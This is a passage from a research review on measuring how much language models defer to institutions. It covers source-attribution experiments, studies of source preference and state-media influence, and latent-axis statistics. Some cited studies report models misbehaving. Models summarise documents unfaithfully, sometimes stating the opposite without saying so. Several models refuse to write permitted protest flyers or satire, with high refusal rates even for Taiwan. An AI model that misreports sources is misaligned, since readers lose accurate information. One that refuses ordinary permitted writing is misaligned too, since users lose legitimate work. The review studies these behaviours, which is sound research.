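which holds for any s above 0.48. Physicians presumably do better than that on licensing questions, so the habit that looks so alarming under wrong endorsements would raise this model's accuracy overall. A rule that also considered the model's own confidence could do better still.

A direct test would record the model's confidence on each plain question, tell it how reliable the source is, and compare the change in its answer with the change Bayes' rule implies. *BASIL* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for sycophancy and finds that the harm depends on whether a model already tends to update too much or too little. Most of the models it tested made significantly larger errors under sycophantic pressure when they already updated too much. Neither Mammen and colleagues nor Kumar and Chopra break down their flips by the model's initial confidence.

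## Testing which institutions a model trusts on contested claims

Trivia experiments count how often a source's endorsement makes a model switch from a right answer to a wrong one. That doesn't work for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether Germany should keep its constitutional limit on public borrowing. For those, a researcher can keep a text fixed, change only who supposedly wrote it, and measure how much the model's response changes.

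The response can take two forms. The model may rate its agreement with a single text, in which case the effect of the source is

shift = agreement with the named source − agreement with no source

Researchers can also have the model choose between two conflicting claims. If it chooses claim A 50% of the time when neither claim has a source, and 62% of the time when A comes from a ministry and B from a blogger, then naming the sources raised its preference for the ministry's claim by 12 percentage points. Both measures show whether a source influenced the model, but not whether that influence brought it closer to the truth.

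### Varying standing and party separately

Named sources often differ in party as well as institutional standing. Suppose a model agrees more with a text on school vaccination rules when it is attributed to the health department of a Democratic-run state than when it is attributed to a conservative blogger. The model may trust health departments, or it may distrust conservatives. Adding two more sources separates these explanations. The table gives invented figures for a model's agreement with the same text attributed to each source.

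| Source of the text | Democratic | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Health department of a state that the party governs | 75% | 65% |
| Blogger who supports the party | 58% | 48% |

The effect of standing is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, or 70 − 53 = 17 points. The effect of party is the average of the left column minus the average of the right, or 66.5 − 56.5 = 10 points. A researcher who used only the Democratic department and the Republican blogger would find a difference of 27 points and could not tell how much of it came from standing and how much from party. The four cells also show whether the two effects add up. They do here, because party makes a difference of 10 points in both rows. If party made no difference among departments and a difference of 20 points among bloggers, the average would still be 10, but party would affect the results only for bloggers.

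*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) tested 12 models on articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that groups left, center and right accounts of the same event. Each model chose one of three articles, with the outlets' names shown, hidden or swapped. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Much of the apparent preference for left-leaning news is therefore a response to the outlet's name.

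A model's preference for one outlet over another could reflect either the outlet's partisan lean or its institutional standing. The models ranked CNN and the BBC high and Fox News low, which would be consistent with trust in certain established newsrooms or bias against the right. Separating these explanations would require testing established right-leaning papers, such as Britain's *Daily Telegraph*, and obscure left-leaning ones. The test also has to use names the model recognizes. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name but in only 53% under its X handle. Telling the models not to favor any outlet had little effect and sometimes increased their preference for left and center outlets.

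### When the author's country changes the rating

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports the largest test of this kind. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, from lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

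When no author was named, the models' agreement with each other's statements averaged more than 90%. Naming an author made little difference by itself. Attributing the text to a language model lowered agreement by less than one point in three models and raised it by 0.6 points in o3-mini. Attributing it to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The largest drop was 6.2 points, in DeepSeek Reasoner, which was built in China. On politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

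Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias, but they doubt that it reflects hostility. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare also fell, from 95% for "a person" to 0% for "a person from the USA", because the proposal didn't match the American system. A general dislike of Chinese sources would not explain why Chinese authors received no visible penalty on environmental topics, or why, on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's and Mistral's agreement was slightly higher for Chinese authors than when no author was given.

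The experiment measures a response to nationality, and "a person from China" has no institutional standing. Official positions still seem to have affected the ratings indirectly, because the models assumed that a citizen should hold the government's view and marked down an author who didn't. In an example closer to deference, DeepSeek rated a pro-independence text 50% when no author was named but 0% when told that it had written the text itself, citing the One-China policy. These examples were selected by Germani and Spitale, so they illustrate a possible mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

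The high starting point also makes the test far better at detecting distrust than deference. When a model already agrees with a statement at 95%, a trusted source can raise agreement by at most 5 points, while a distrusted one can lower it by up to 95. With statements that the model rates near 50% without a source, agreement would have about equal room to rise or fall.

### When the effect of a source depends on the argument

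In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) reinterprets the Taiwan example as a judgment about fit, in which the model gives an argument a lower score because the supposed author seems unlikely to have made it. Loi tested this idea in a preregistered experiment with six short texts, one for each side of three debates: American AI policy, Germany's debt limit and Swiss nuclear energy. Five chat models and one specialized evaluator rated how strong each text was when it was attributed to different organizations. Each rating came from a separate request, and 2,976 ratings were usable.

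The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Text on AI policy | CODEPINK (anti-war group) | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.36 | 0.64 | +0.28 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

With GPT-6 Sol, the College Republicans' name raised the national-security argument's score by 0.28 but left the civil-rights argument's score almost unchanged. A general preference for the group would have raised both scores by about the same amount. The average difference, 0.13, does not describe the result for either text. A researcher would have reported a strong preference for a Republican group after testing only the national-security argument, and no preference after testing only the civil-rights argument.

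A mismatch between a source and an argument can also raise a score. In an earlier exploratory audit, Loi had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o rate German and Swiss policy arguments attributed to a series of names. Claude scored a defense of the debt limit 0.65 without a source and 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, a leader of the Social Democrats. It gave the lower score because the argument seemed inconsistent with her party's views. In another conversation, an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. Claude reasoned that conditions must be severe if even Lindner wanted reform. It stated no rule for when an unexpected position should raise or lower a score.

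The audit is weak evidence on its own, because the model usually rated the same text seven times in one conversation and could compare its answers. The preregistered experiment avoids that problem but has no condition without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or College Republicans' name raised it. Fit also doesn't explain every result, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated two German organizations differently depending on the text, although Loi had placed both on the same side of the debt debate. GPT-4o and the specialized evaluator showed only small effects on every pair.

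Loi's experiment measures how a source changes the perceived strength of an argument. Most of its sources are partisan or advocacy groups, so it provides little evidence about deference to public bodies. But it shows that the two-by-two design needs a third factor, the side of the debate each text supports. Each of the four sources should appear on texts from both sides, which makes eight cells. Each text should also be something the institution could plausibly publish, because otherwise doubt about the attribution will look like distrust of the institution.

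### Ranking governments, newspapers and individuals

*Whose Facts Win?* isolated standing by removing politics altogether. Its researchers took fictional people, buildings, companies and events and wrote pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. They credited the tables to fictional sources of four kinds: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. Thirteen open-weight models then chose between the two versions in 7,440 such conflicts, each presented in both orders. The score for a source was

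source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to version A. Because both versions were plausible and nothing in them was real, neither the models' knowledge nor their politics could favor one over the other.

Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Each model was also consistent, so one that preferred agencies to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred agencies to individuals. The models favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. The ranking mostly held when the models were allowed to say that the question had no answer.

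Repetition overturned it. The researchers set one government table against social media users in three ways.

| What opposed the government's version | Average change in preference | Which version the models favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | The users' |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | The government's |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | The user's |

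Adding a second source moved the models only slightly when the text appeared once, but repeating the text from the same source moved them a great deal, so the models were responding to repetition and not to independent support. The preference for institutions was also small in some models. Gemma-3-4B favored the government over social media users by 3.4 points, while repetition had an effect of 33.2 points. Instructing the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources. Extra training of Gemma-3-4B, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition to 7.2 points.

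The same study compared these choices with the models' answers to a direct question about which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was significantly reversed. A questionnaire about trust would therefore exaggerate most of the preferences and get about a fifth of them backward.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring institutional deference, because an agency's name changes which claim the model adopts while the rest of the evidence stays fixed. But a civil registry is the best source for a date of birth, and the models had no other basis for choosing, so their preference was probably warranted. This preference doesn't show that they would follow a finance ministry on whether a tax cut pays for itself. A researcher could extend the method to contested claims by replacing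 the dates with opposing policy arguments and using the eight cells described above.

Any such extension depends on the model taking in what the source said. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarize documents that presented a claim as the finding of a large study by several institutions. Each document had two versions, which differed only in whether the claim agreed with or contradicted what models generally believe. Every model summarized the contradicting version less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and some summaries reported the opposite of the document without saying so. Presenting a claim as an institutional finding evidently didn't stop models from misreporting it when it conflicted with their training.

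Unfaithful summaries are less of a problem for contested claims. On political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where the models had no firm belief, at least 86.6% of summaries were faithful under a plain prompt. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason first lowered its rate of faithful summaries on these questions to 30.7%, mostly because it recast the documents as fiction or satire. Zahraei and colleagues varied the claim, not the source, so their gap isn't a deference score. But the gap is a reason to ask for a one-sentence summary of each text before the rating, and to set aside ratings of texts that the model misreported.

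### Whose institutions?

*Whose Facts Win?* uses the word "government" without referring to an actual one. Real governments differ in how much they control what people write, and therefore in how much of a model's training text reflects their views. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), which reports six linked studies, five of them about China.

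Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages matching about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state-coordinated news, which suggests that their training data included it.

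To test the effect, Waight and colleagues gave an open-weight model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese government, its answers were more favorable to that government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did ordinary web text. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the retrained model answered that China is a democratic country.

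They then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each prompt was in, and they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, so the model's answers weren't simply more positive in Chinese. The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favorable to the government than answers in English. That result is a correlation, and text in a country's own language may portray the country more favorably for reasons other than state control. The experiment with Llama 2 makes the state's role more plausible but doesn't show how large that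 role is in commercial models.

These studies measure favorability toward governments, but they can't establish deference. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a model would often have seen the state's wording with no sign of its source. It could have absorbed the wording because the text was common, much as the models in *Whose Facts Win?* followed whichever table appeared twice. As with the trivia experiments, a test that only adds a source's name to the prompt would miss this influence.

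Waight and colleagues also ran a small study of vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, and concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models in a similar way. This case is more relevant to deference research because the text comes from health authorities and the claims are specific enough to check. However, if a model's answers differ between languages, that could simply mean it has learned each country's schedule correctly.

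#### Favorability toward leaders

Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, compared eight models in English and Mandarin using two measures. One was the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire for detecting authoritarian attitudes. The models rated 30 statements, such as "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.89 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.03, well below the midpoint of 3.5. Every model scored higher in Mandarin, four of them significantly, and Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86.

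The F-scale measures values rather than deference. Agreeing with an item always counts as authoritarian, so a model that agrees more readily in Mandarin would score as more authoritarian in that language even if its values were the same.

The second measure, FavScore, averages the answers to 39 survey questions about a national leader, on a scale from −1 (unfavorable) to +1 (favorable). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues applied it to the leaders of 197 countries and averaged the scores for authoritarian and democratic governments. The effect of changing the language differed among four of the models.

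| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Democratic leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic leaders, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin. DeepSeek V3 raised its ratings only for those leaders, as one would expect if Mandarin text were more favorable to authoritarian governments in particular. Gemini rated both authoritarian and other leaders about 0.2 higher, so the gap between them didn't shrink. A general tendency to give higher ratings in Mandarin would explain Gemini's scores better than sympathy for authoritarian rule.

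The models also named role models for 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the people they named were political figures, and about 36% of those were authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45% and 42%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that the models may have taken "role model" to mean a historically important person. FavScore and the role-model lists both measure favorability toward leaders, which is also different from deference.

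#### Refusing to criticize

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) mainly measured refusal. The board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, tested ten models in March 2026 with prompts about five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It sent every prompt in English from an address in Australia, so neither the user's language nor the law at the user's location could explain a difference between places.

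On average, the models refused 14% of the board's requests for a protest flyer or a satirical poem about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates differed widely among models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
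| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some refusals mentioned local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to break Thailand's ban on insulting the king. Yet Taiwan, which protects political speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, and Anthropic's models refused most often there. Taiwan has no comparable law, so a broader caution about disputes involving China is a likelier explanation for those refusals.

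A model can decline to write a flyer against a government and still disapprove of it. The board also asked whether there were good reasons to support or to protest against each authority. The models that answered were less likely to recommend supporting the authorities in the restrictive places. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest there, but usually because protesters might be harmed or arrested. A score that combined refusal with favorability would therefore average two opposing tendencies.

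### One score or several

The best evidence for a general deference score is the ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*, which was similar in nearly all 13 models and held across several kinds of fictional fact. But that study used generic agencies, and models seem to respond to particular names when the sources are real. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, and compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. All 12 models favored items from Walmart, while only two favored Target, a similar retailer. Ten favored Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

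The model's preferences for certain sites could outweigh an item's quality. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose exactly one. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a site it preferred and the better item came from a site it avoided, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. Relabeling the same item with a preferred site's name also made the model more likely to choose it. If models distinguish this sharply between two retailers, a researcher can't assume that they treat two health agencies alike, although shops aren't public bodies.

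A model's trust in an institution also depends on the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* as the venue for health papers 96% of the time and for computer vision papers 19% of the time. This is sensible, but a single score across all subjects would not show it. A model that trusts a central bank on inflation and ignores it on vaccines would get the same middling score as one that half-trusts the bank on everything.

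Scores may also change between model generations, and the evidence on the direction is mixed. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-4o committed to a moral view 90% of the time when the prompt described it as the model's own earlier judgment and 29% of the time when a third party suggested it. The effect was much smaller in five newer models. Song and colleagues, however, found stronger preferences among websites in newer Qwen and Llama models than in older ones.

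For now, separate scores for each kind of institution, in a stated country and language, are easier to defend than one general score. Suppose one model's agreement rises by 20 points for a health agency and 18 for a statistics office but falls by 2 for an interior ministry. Another model's agreement rises by 12 points for each. Both average 12, but only the second model's results suggest a general tendency to defer. A general score would be meaningful if the models that deferred most to health agencies also deferred most to courts, central banks and statistics offices. None of these studies tested enough real public bodies to show whether that is the case.

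## Finding the axis in the data instead of assuming it

A researcher can look for a general tendency to defer without deciding beforehand which claims belong together. They collect many answers and search for a few dimensions, called latent axes, that account for the correlations among the answers. Uscinski and colleagues found their anti-establishment dimension in survey answers this way, and two MIT researchers found a similar one in newspapers.

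### Two axes in newspapers

D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-Learning media bias*, tried to identify the newspaper that published an article using only the article's phrases. They downloaded about three million articles that 100 news outlets published in 2019 and 2020, sorted them by topic with software, and analyzed 779,174 of them. They deleted direct quotations to keep only the journalists' own wording. For each topic, they took the 10,000 most common phrases and ranked them by how much each revealed about the outlet. After removing phrases that came almost entirely from one outlet, they screened the top 1,000 by hand for relevance.

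The result for each topic is a table of counts, with a row for each phrase and a column for each newspaper. D'Alonzo and Tegmark modeled each expected count as a sum of three products:

expected count ≈ w₁u₁v₁ + w₂u₂v₂ + w₃u₃v₃

Here u is the phrase's position on an axis, v is the newspaper's position on the same axis, and w is the axis's overall weight. For most topics, the exponential of a sum like this fitted better. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to find such values, minimizes squared errors. It can predict negative counts and doesn't account for some counts being much more precise than others. D'Alonzo and Tegmark instead chose the values that made the observed counts most probable under a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts. One of the three components mostly reflects how common each phrase is and how much each newspaper publishes. The other two place every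 phrase and newspaper on a map.

In articles about Black Lives Matter, the horizontal axis of the map ran from the political left to the political right. The conservative site PJ Media used "riots" 0.97 times per article and the *New York Times* 0.02 times. In articles about abortion, the main axis separated outlets that wrote "fetus" from those that wrote "unborn babies". Outlets' positions on the two axes correlated at 0.90, although the topics have little to do with each other.

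Articles about military spending divided the newspapers differently. The table gives the average number of uses per article.

| Phrase | The Canary | American Conservative | Fox News | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "military industrial complex" | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "defense spending" | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

D'Alonzo and Tegmark call the second dimension of their map "establishment bias". CNN was right next to Fox News and the *National Review* on the map. The Canary, a left-wing site, shared a phrase with the *American Conservative* that Fox News and CNN almost never used. In coverage of Venezuela, critical outlets preferred "imperialism" and "regime change", while pro-establishment outlets preferred "interim president". In coverage of police shootings, pro-establishment outlets used the passive voice more ("was shot dead"), and critical outlets preferred "killed" to "shot".

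The military spending axis correlated at 0.90 with the Venezuela axis and at 0.75 with the nuclear weapons axis. The second correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the military spending and nuclear weapons topics each have exactly 45,802 articles and so probably share one pool of text. Venezuela has a different number of articles, 17,142.

To combine the topics, D'Alonzo and Tegmark calculated the correlations among 56 topic axes and extracted the two patterns that accounted for most of them. They then rotated the resulting map by 45 degrees so that one cluster of topics lay near each axis. The researchers chose this rotation, while the rest of the map came from the data.

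D'Alonzo and Tegmark checked the result against human ratings not used in the calculation. The left-right ratings came from AllSides, and the establishment ratings came mainly from Swiss Policy Research, which classified outlets by whether they normally accept or challenge claims by powerful bodies such as governments and large corporations. On the final map, left-rated outlets were mostly on one side and right-rated ones on the other, with pro-establishment outlets toward the top. D'Alonzo and Tegmark call the agreement fairly good, but they show it in a colored plot rather than giving a correlation. They also note that the establishment ratings roughly track newspaper size, so the vertical axis may partly separate large newsrooms from small ones.

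The axes remained mixed in several places. Venezuela coverage also had a smaller left-right split. One Israel axis correlated with the Black Lives Matter axis at 0.57 and with the military spending axis at 0.69. The *American Conservative* was on the right on abortion and immigration but on the left on foreign intervention, so its average position was near the center. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* was on the right because it often used the word "socialism", as conservative outlets do when they attack socialism. A phrase count can't show whether the writer approves. Asking models whether they agree with whole claims avoids that problem.

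### A worked example with four models

For models, the table has a row for each model and a column for each claim, and each cell records how often the model agrees. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that earlier survey studies of models apparently all ignored correlations between questions, which this method depends on. The percentages below are invented, and the claims are official positions from the crossed item set described earlier.

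| Model | Humans have warmed the planet | A $15 minimum wage would reduce poverty | A $15 minimum wage would reduce employment | Mueller's inquiry did not establish a conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 55 | 50 | 80 | 75 |
| D | 35 | 30 | 60 | 55 |

The researcher first centers the table by subtracting each column's average. The warming column averages 65, so its values become +30, +10, −10 and −30. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, which is the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. In this example, two components reproduce the whole table.

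| Model | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +20 |
| B | +40 | −20 |
| C | −40 | +20 |
| D | −40 | −20 |

Component 1 weights the two left-coded claims at +0.5 and the two right-coded claims at −0.5, so it measures partisan lean. It accounts for 80% of the variance. Component 2 weights all four claims at +0.5, so it measures agreement with official positions regardless of party. It accounts for the other 20%. Models A and B lean equally far left, but A is more deferential.

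The method still needs claims coded both ways. With only the warming and poverty columns, a single component would account for everything.

### Choosing, rotating and naming the components

With real data, dozens of components each explain a little of the variance, and the researcher must decide how many to keep. A fixed threshold is risky. Keeping only enough components to explain 70% of the variance would discard deference in the example above, because lean alone explains 80%. The same threshold can also keep different numbers of components for similar systems. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted components from the activations that three open models produced for about 240 character traits. Reaching 70% took four components in Gemma and Qwen but seven in Llama. A better method is to shuffle each column of the table separately, which destroys the correlations between claims, and extract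 components again. After many shuffles, the researcher keeps only the real components that explain more variance than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

The next step is to rotate the axes. Any two axes on a flat map can turn together without changing how well they describe the points, so the researcher needs a reason to prefer one direction. The most common method, varimax, searches for axes on which each claim has either a large weight or almost none. In the example, varimax would turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one would measure endorsement of left-coded official positions and the other endorsement of right-coded ones. These are the rates e_L and e_R from the crossed item set, and they describe the data just as well as lean and deference do.

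To get axes that measure lean and deference, the researcher can add two kinds of anchor claim. An official position not associated with any party, such as the safety of genetically modified food, should have weight only on the deference axis. A value associated with a party but on which no public body takes a position, such as whether large differences in income are unfair, should have weight only on the lean axis. The researcher then rotates the axes until the anchors fit this pattern as closely as possible.

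The axis names also need testing, because people can find a plausible name for almost any list of claims. Before the analysis, the researcher sets aside some anchor claims and writes down how the models should respond to them if each name is right. In the example, models A and C should agree with a held-out finding on food safety about 20 points more often than B and D. If A and B agree with it more than C and D instead, "deference" is the wrong name for the axis.

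Two related methods suit some data better. Factor analysis models only the variation that claims share and treats the rest as specific to each claim, so noisy answers distort it less. The item response models described earlier work directly with yes-or-no answers. With two dimensions, the formula is

probability of agreeing = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁ × lean + a₂ × deference − b)))

where a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the claim depends on each dimension, and b is how hard it is to agree with. As *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) explains, these models assume local independence: once we know a respondent's traits, the answer to one claim tells us nothing more about the answer to another. The two minimum-wage claims might violate this assumption, because both come from one Congressional Budget Office document. A model that distrusts that document could reject both, which would create a small extra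 component about the document alone.

### Too few independent models

A survey can have thousands of respondents, but a study of language models rarely includes more than a few dozen models. After centering, a table of scores for n models has at most n − 1 components. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on ten political values, so its table has at most seven components, too few to show whether all ten values are distinct.

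The real limit is tighter still, because models from one developer resemble each other. If each family has k models whose answers correlate at ρ, then n models carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Forty models in families of four, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth about 12. The problem is visible in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which ran a principal component analysis on models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The models clustered by provider, with the newer OpenAI models to the left of all the others. A component like that could describe one company's training and still look like a general trait.

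Researchers can check for this by removing one family at a time and repeating the analysis. They can also look for claims that models from different families answer differently even when they have the same estimated traits, which psychologists call differential item functioning. A claim about Taiwan might show this pattern in Chinese models. Wachter and colleagues recommend item response models partly for their ability to detect it.

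Giving one model many personas doesn't supply the missing rows. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had three families of open models imitate 3,268 adults from Chile, France and Brazil and choose between pairs of policy proposals. In the main comparisons, the imitations had only 0.4–10.5% of the real people's variance. The Chilean imitations showed a clear left-right axis when the prompt stated the person's own left-right position. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia removed that line, a classifier could no longer predict the person's side better than by always guessing the more common one, so the axis had come from the prompt.

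Retraining one model many times has a similar weakness, because differences among the copies wouldn't necessarily reflect politics or deference. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that extra training moved models' scores on the test, but that text rich in political content didn't shift them differently from neutral text.

A more promising solution is to take the axes from people or newspapers and place the models on them. A researcher could fit two dimensions to the answers of several thousand survey respondents, ask models the same questions, and use the weights from the human fit to calculate each model's position. Or the researcher could have models write news reports on D'Alonzo and Tegmark's topics and count their phrases to place them on the newspaper axes. Both versions assume that answers or phrases that occur together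 in the human data also occur together in models' output, which the researcher would have to check.

### Components that measure answering style

The largest differences between models may have nothing to do with politics. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026), an audit of seven leading models, found that without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" for 81.6% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for 6.4%. This could easily be mistaken for a difference in deference. If most models agree with most official positions, a model that usually answers "neutral" will show below-average agreement with nearly all of them, and will look skeptical of institutions when it is only noncommittal.

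Missing answers do the same if the researcher records them as neutral. Bućan and colleagues found that their software had recorded unreadable answers this way. Correcting the error moved the main results by at most 0.124 percentage points, but only because very few answers were unreadable. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, a 43-model study described below, open models answered 76% of political questions on average and closed ones 45%. If the researchers had recorded the missing answers as zeros, a component could have separated open models from closed ones. The length of open-ended answers can have a similar effect, because a long answer is more likely to mention both sides and get a score near the middle.

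A model's habit of agreeing with statements can also produce an axis that looks like deference. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) calculated personality profiles for 56 models twice, once from statements where agreement indicates a trait and once from statements where disagreement does. The two profiles should match if the trait is real. The paper attributes most of the apparent consistency in the models' answers to response bias. A researcher can apply the same check by extracting one deference axis from claims that affirm official positions and another from claims that deny them, then comparing the two.

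The simplest safeguard is to correlate every component with each model's refusal, neutral-answer and agreement rates, its average answer length, and its score on a general knowledge test. The test score is included because knowledge also raises agreement with official positions.

### Critics at both extremes

Component, factor and standard item response methods also assume that agreement with a claim steadily rises or falls along each axis. This assumption often fails for official positions. Suppose an environmental agency says that its limit on a pollutant is adequate. A model far to the left might disagree because the limit is too loose, and one far to the right because it is too strict. Both give the same answer, so the analysis treats them as similar.

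Political scientists call this pattern "ends against the middle". *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) gives the example of a survey statement that current enforcement of immigration laws is fine. Moderates agree, while liberals and conservatives disagree for opposite reasons. The pattern also occurs in Congress, where members at the extremes sometimes vote against a bill that moves policy in their direction because it doesn't go far enough.

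Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use an unfolding model, in which agreement is highest at some point on the axis and falls on both sides of it. If d is the distance between the respondent and that point, the yes-or-no version of their model is equivalent to

probability of agreeing = A / (A + B)

A = e^(−ατ) × (e^(αd/2) + e^(−αd/2))

B = e^(3αd/2) + e^(−3αd/2)

The two terms in B represent disagreeing from one side and from the other. α is how sharply the claim separates respondents, and τ sets the distance from the peak at which agreement gives way to disagreement. With α = 1 and τ = −1, a respondent agrees 73% of the time at the peak, 57% one unit away on either side, and 29% two units away.

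A researcher could find deference that isn't there. In a hypothetical set of five models, partisan lean runs from left to right at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and institutional endorsement has no effect on their answers. The models agree with moderate official positions 29%, 57%, 73%, 57% and 29% of the time. A principal component analysis of these claims together with ordinary partisan ones would find a left-right component and a separate component on which the centrist model scores highest. The second component would be uncorrelated with lean and would predict agreement with official positions, so the researcher would probably name it deference, even though the models differ only in lean.

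A plot of the two components would reveal the mistake, because the five models would form an arch. If deference is a real second dimension, some models with the same lean should differ in how often they endorse official positions, as models A and B do in the worked example. With only a few models, all close together on the left, it would be impossible to distinguish an arch from scattered points.

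Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, note that adding dimensions to a standard model often fails to fix the poor fit and makes the results harder to interpret. Unfolding models do better with such data, and in Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's simulations, their unfolding model gave almost the same estimates as standard methods when the extremes didn't vote together. But unfolding models are difficult to estimate because several quite different solutions can fit the same data well.

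Changing the questions is easier than improving the statistics. The researcher can ask in separate conversations whether the agency's limit is too loose and whether it is too strict, instead of asking whether it is adequate. The left-wing critic agrees only that it is too loose, the right-wing critic only that it is too strict, and a model that follows the agency rejects both claims.

### What studies of models have found

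No published study appears to have found an establishment or institutional-trust axis in language models' answers. The closest work either sets its axes in advance or extracts components that measure something else.

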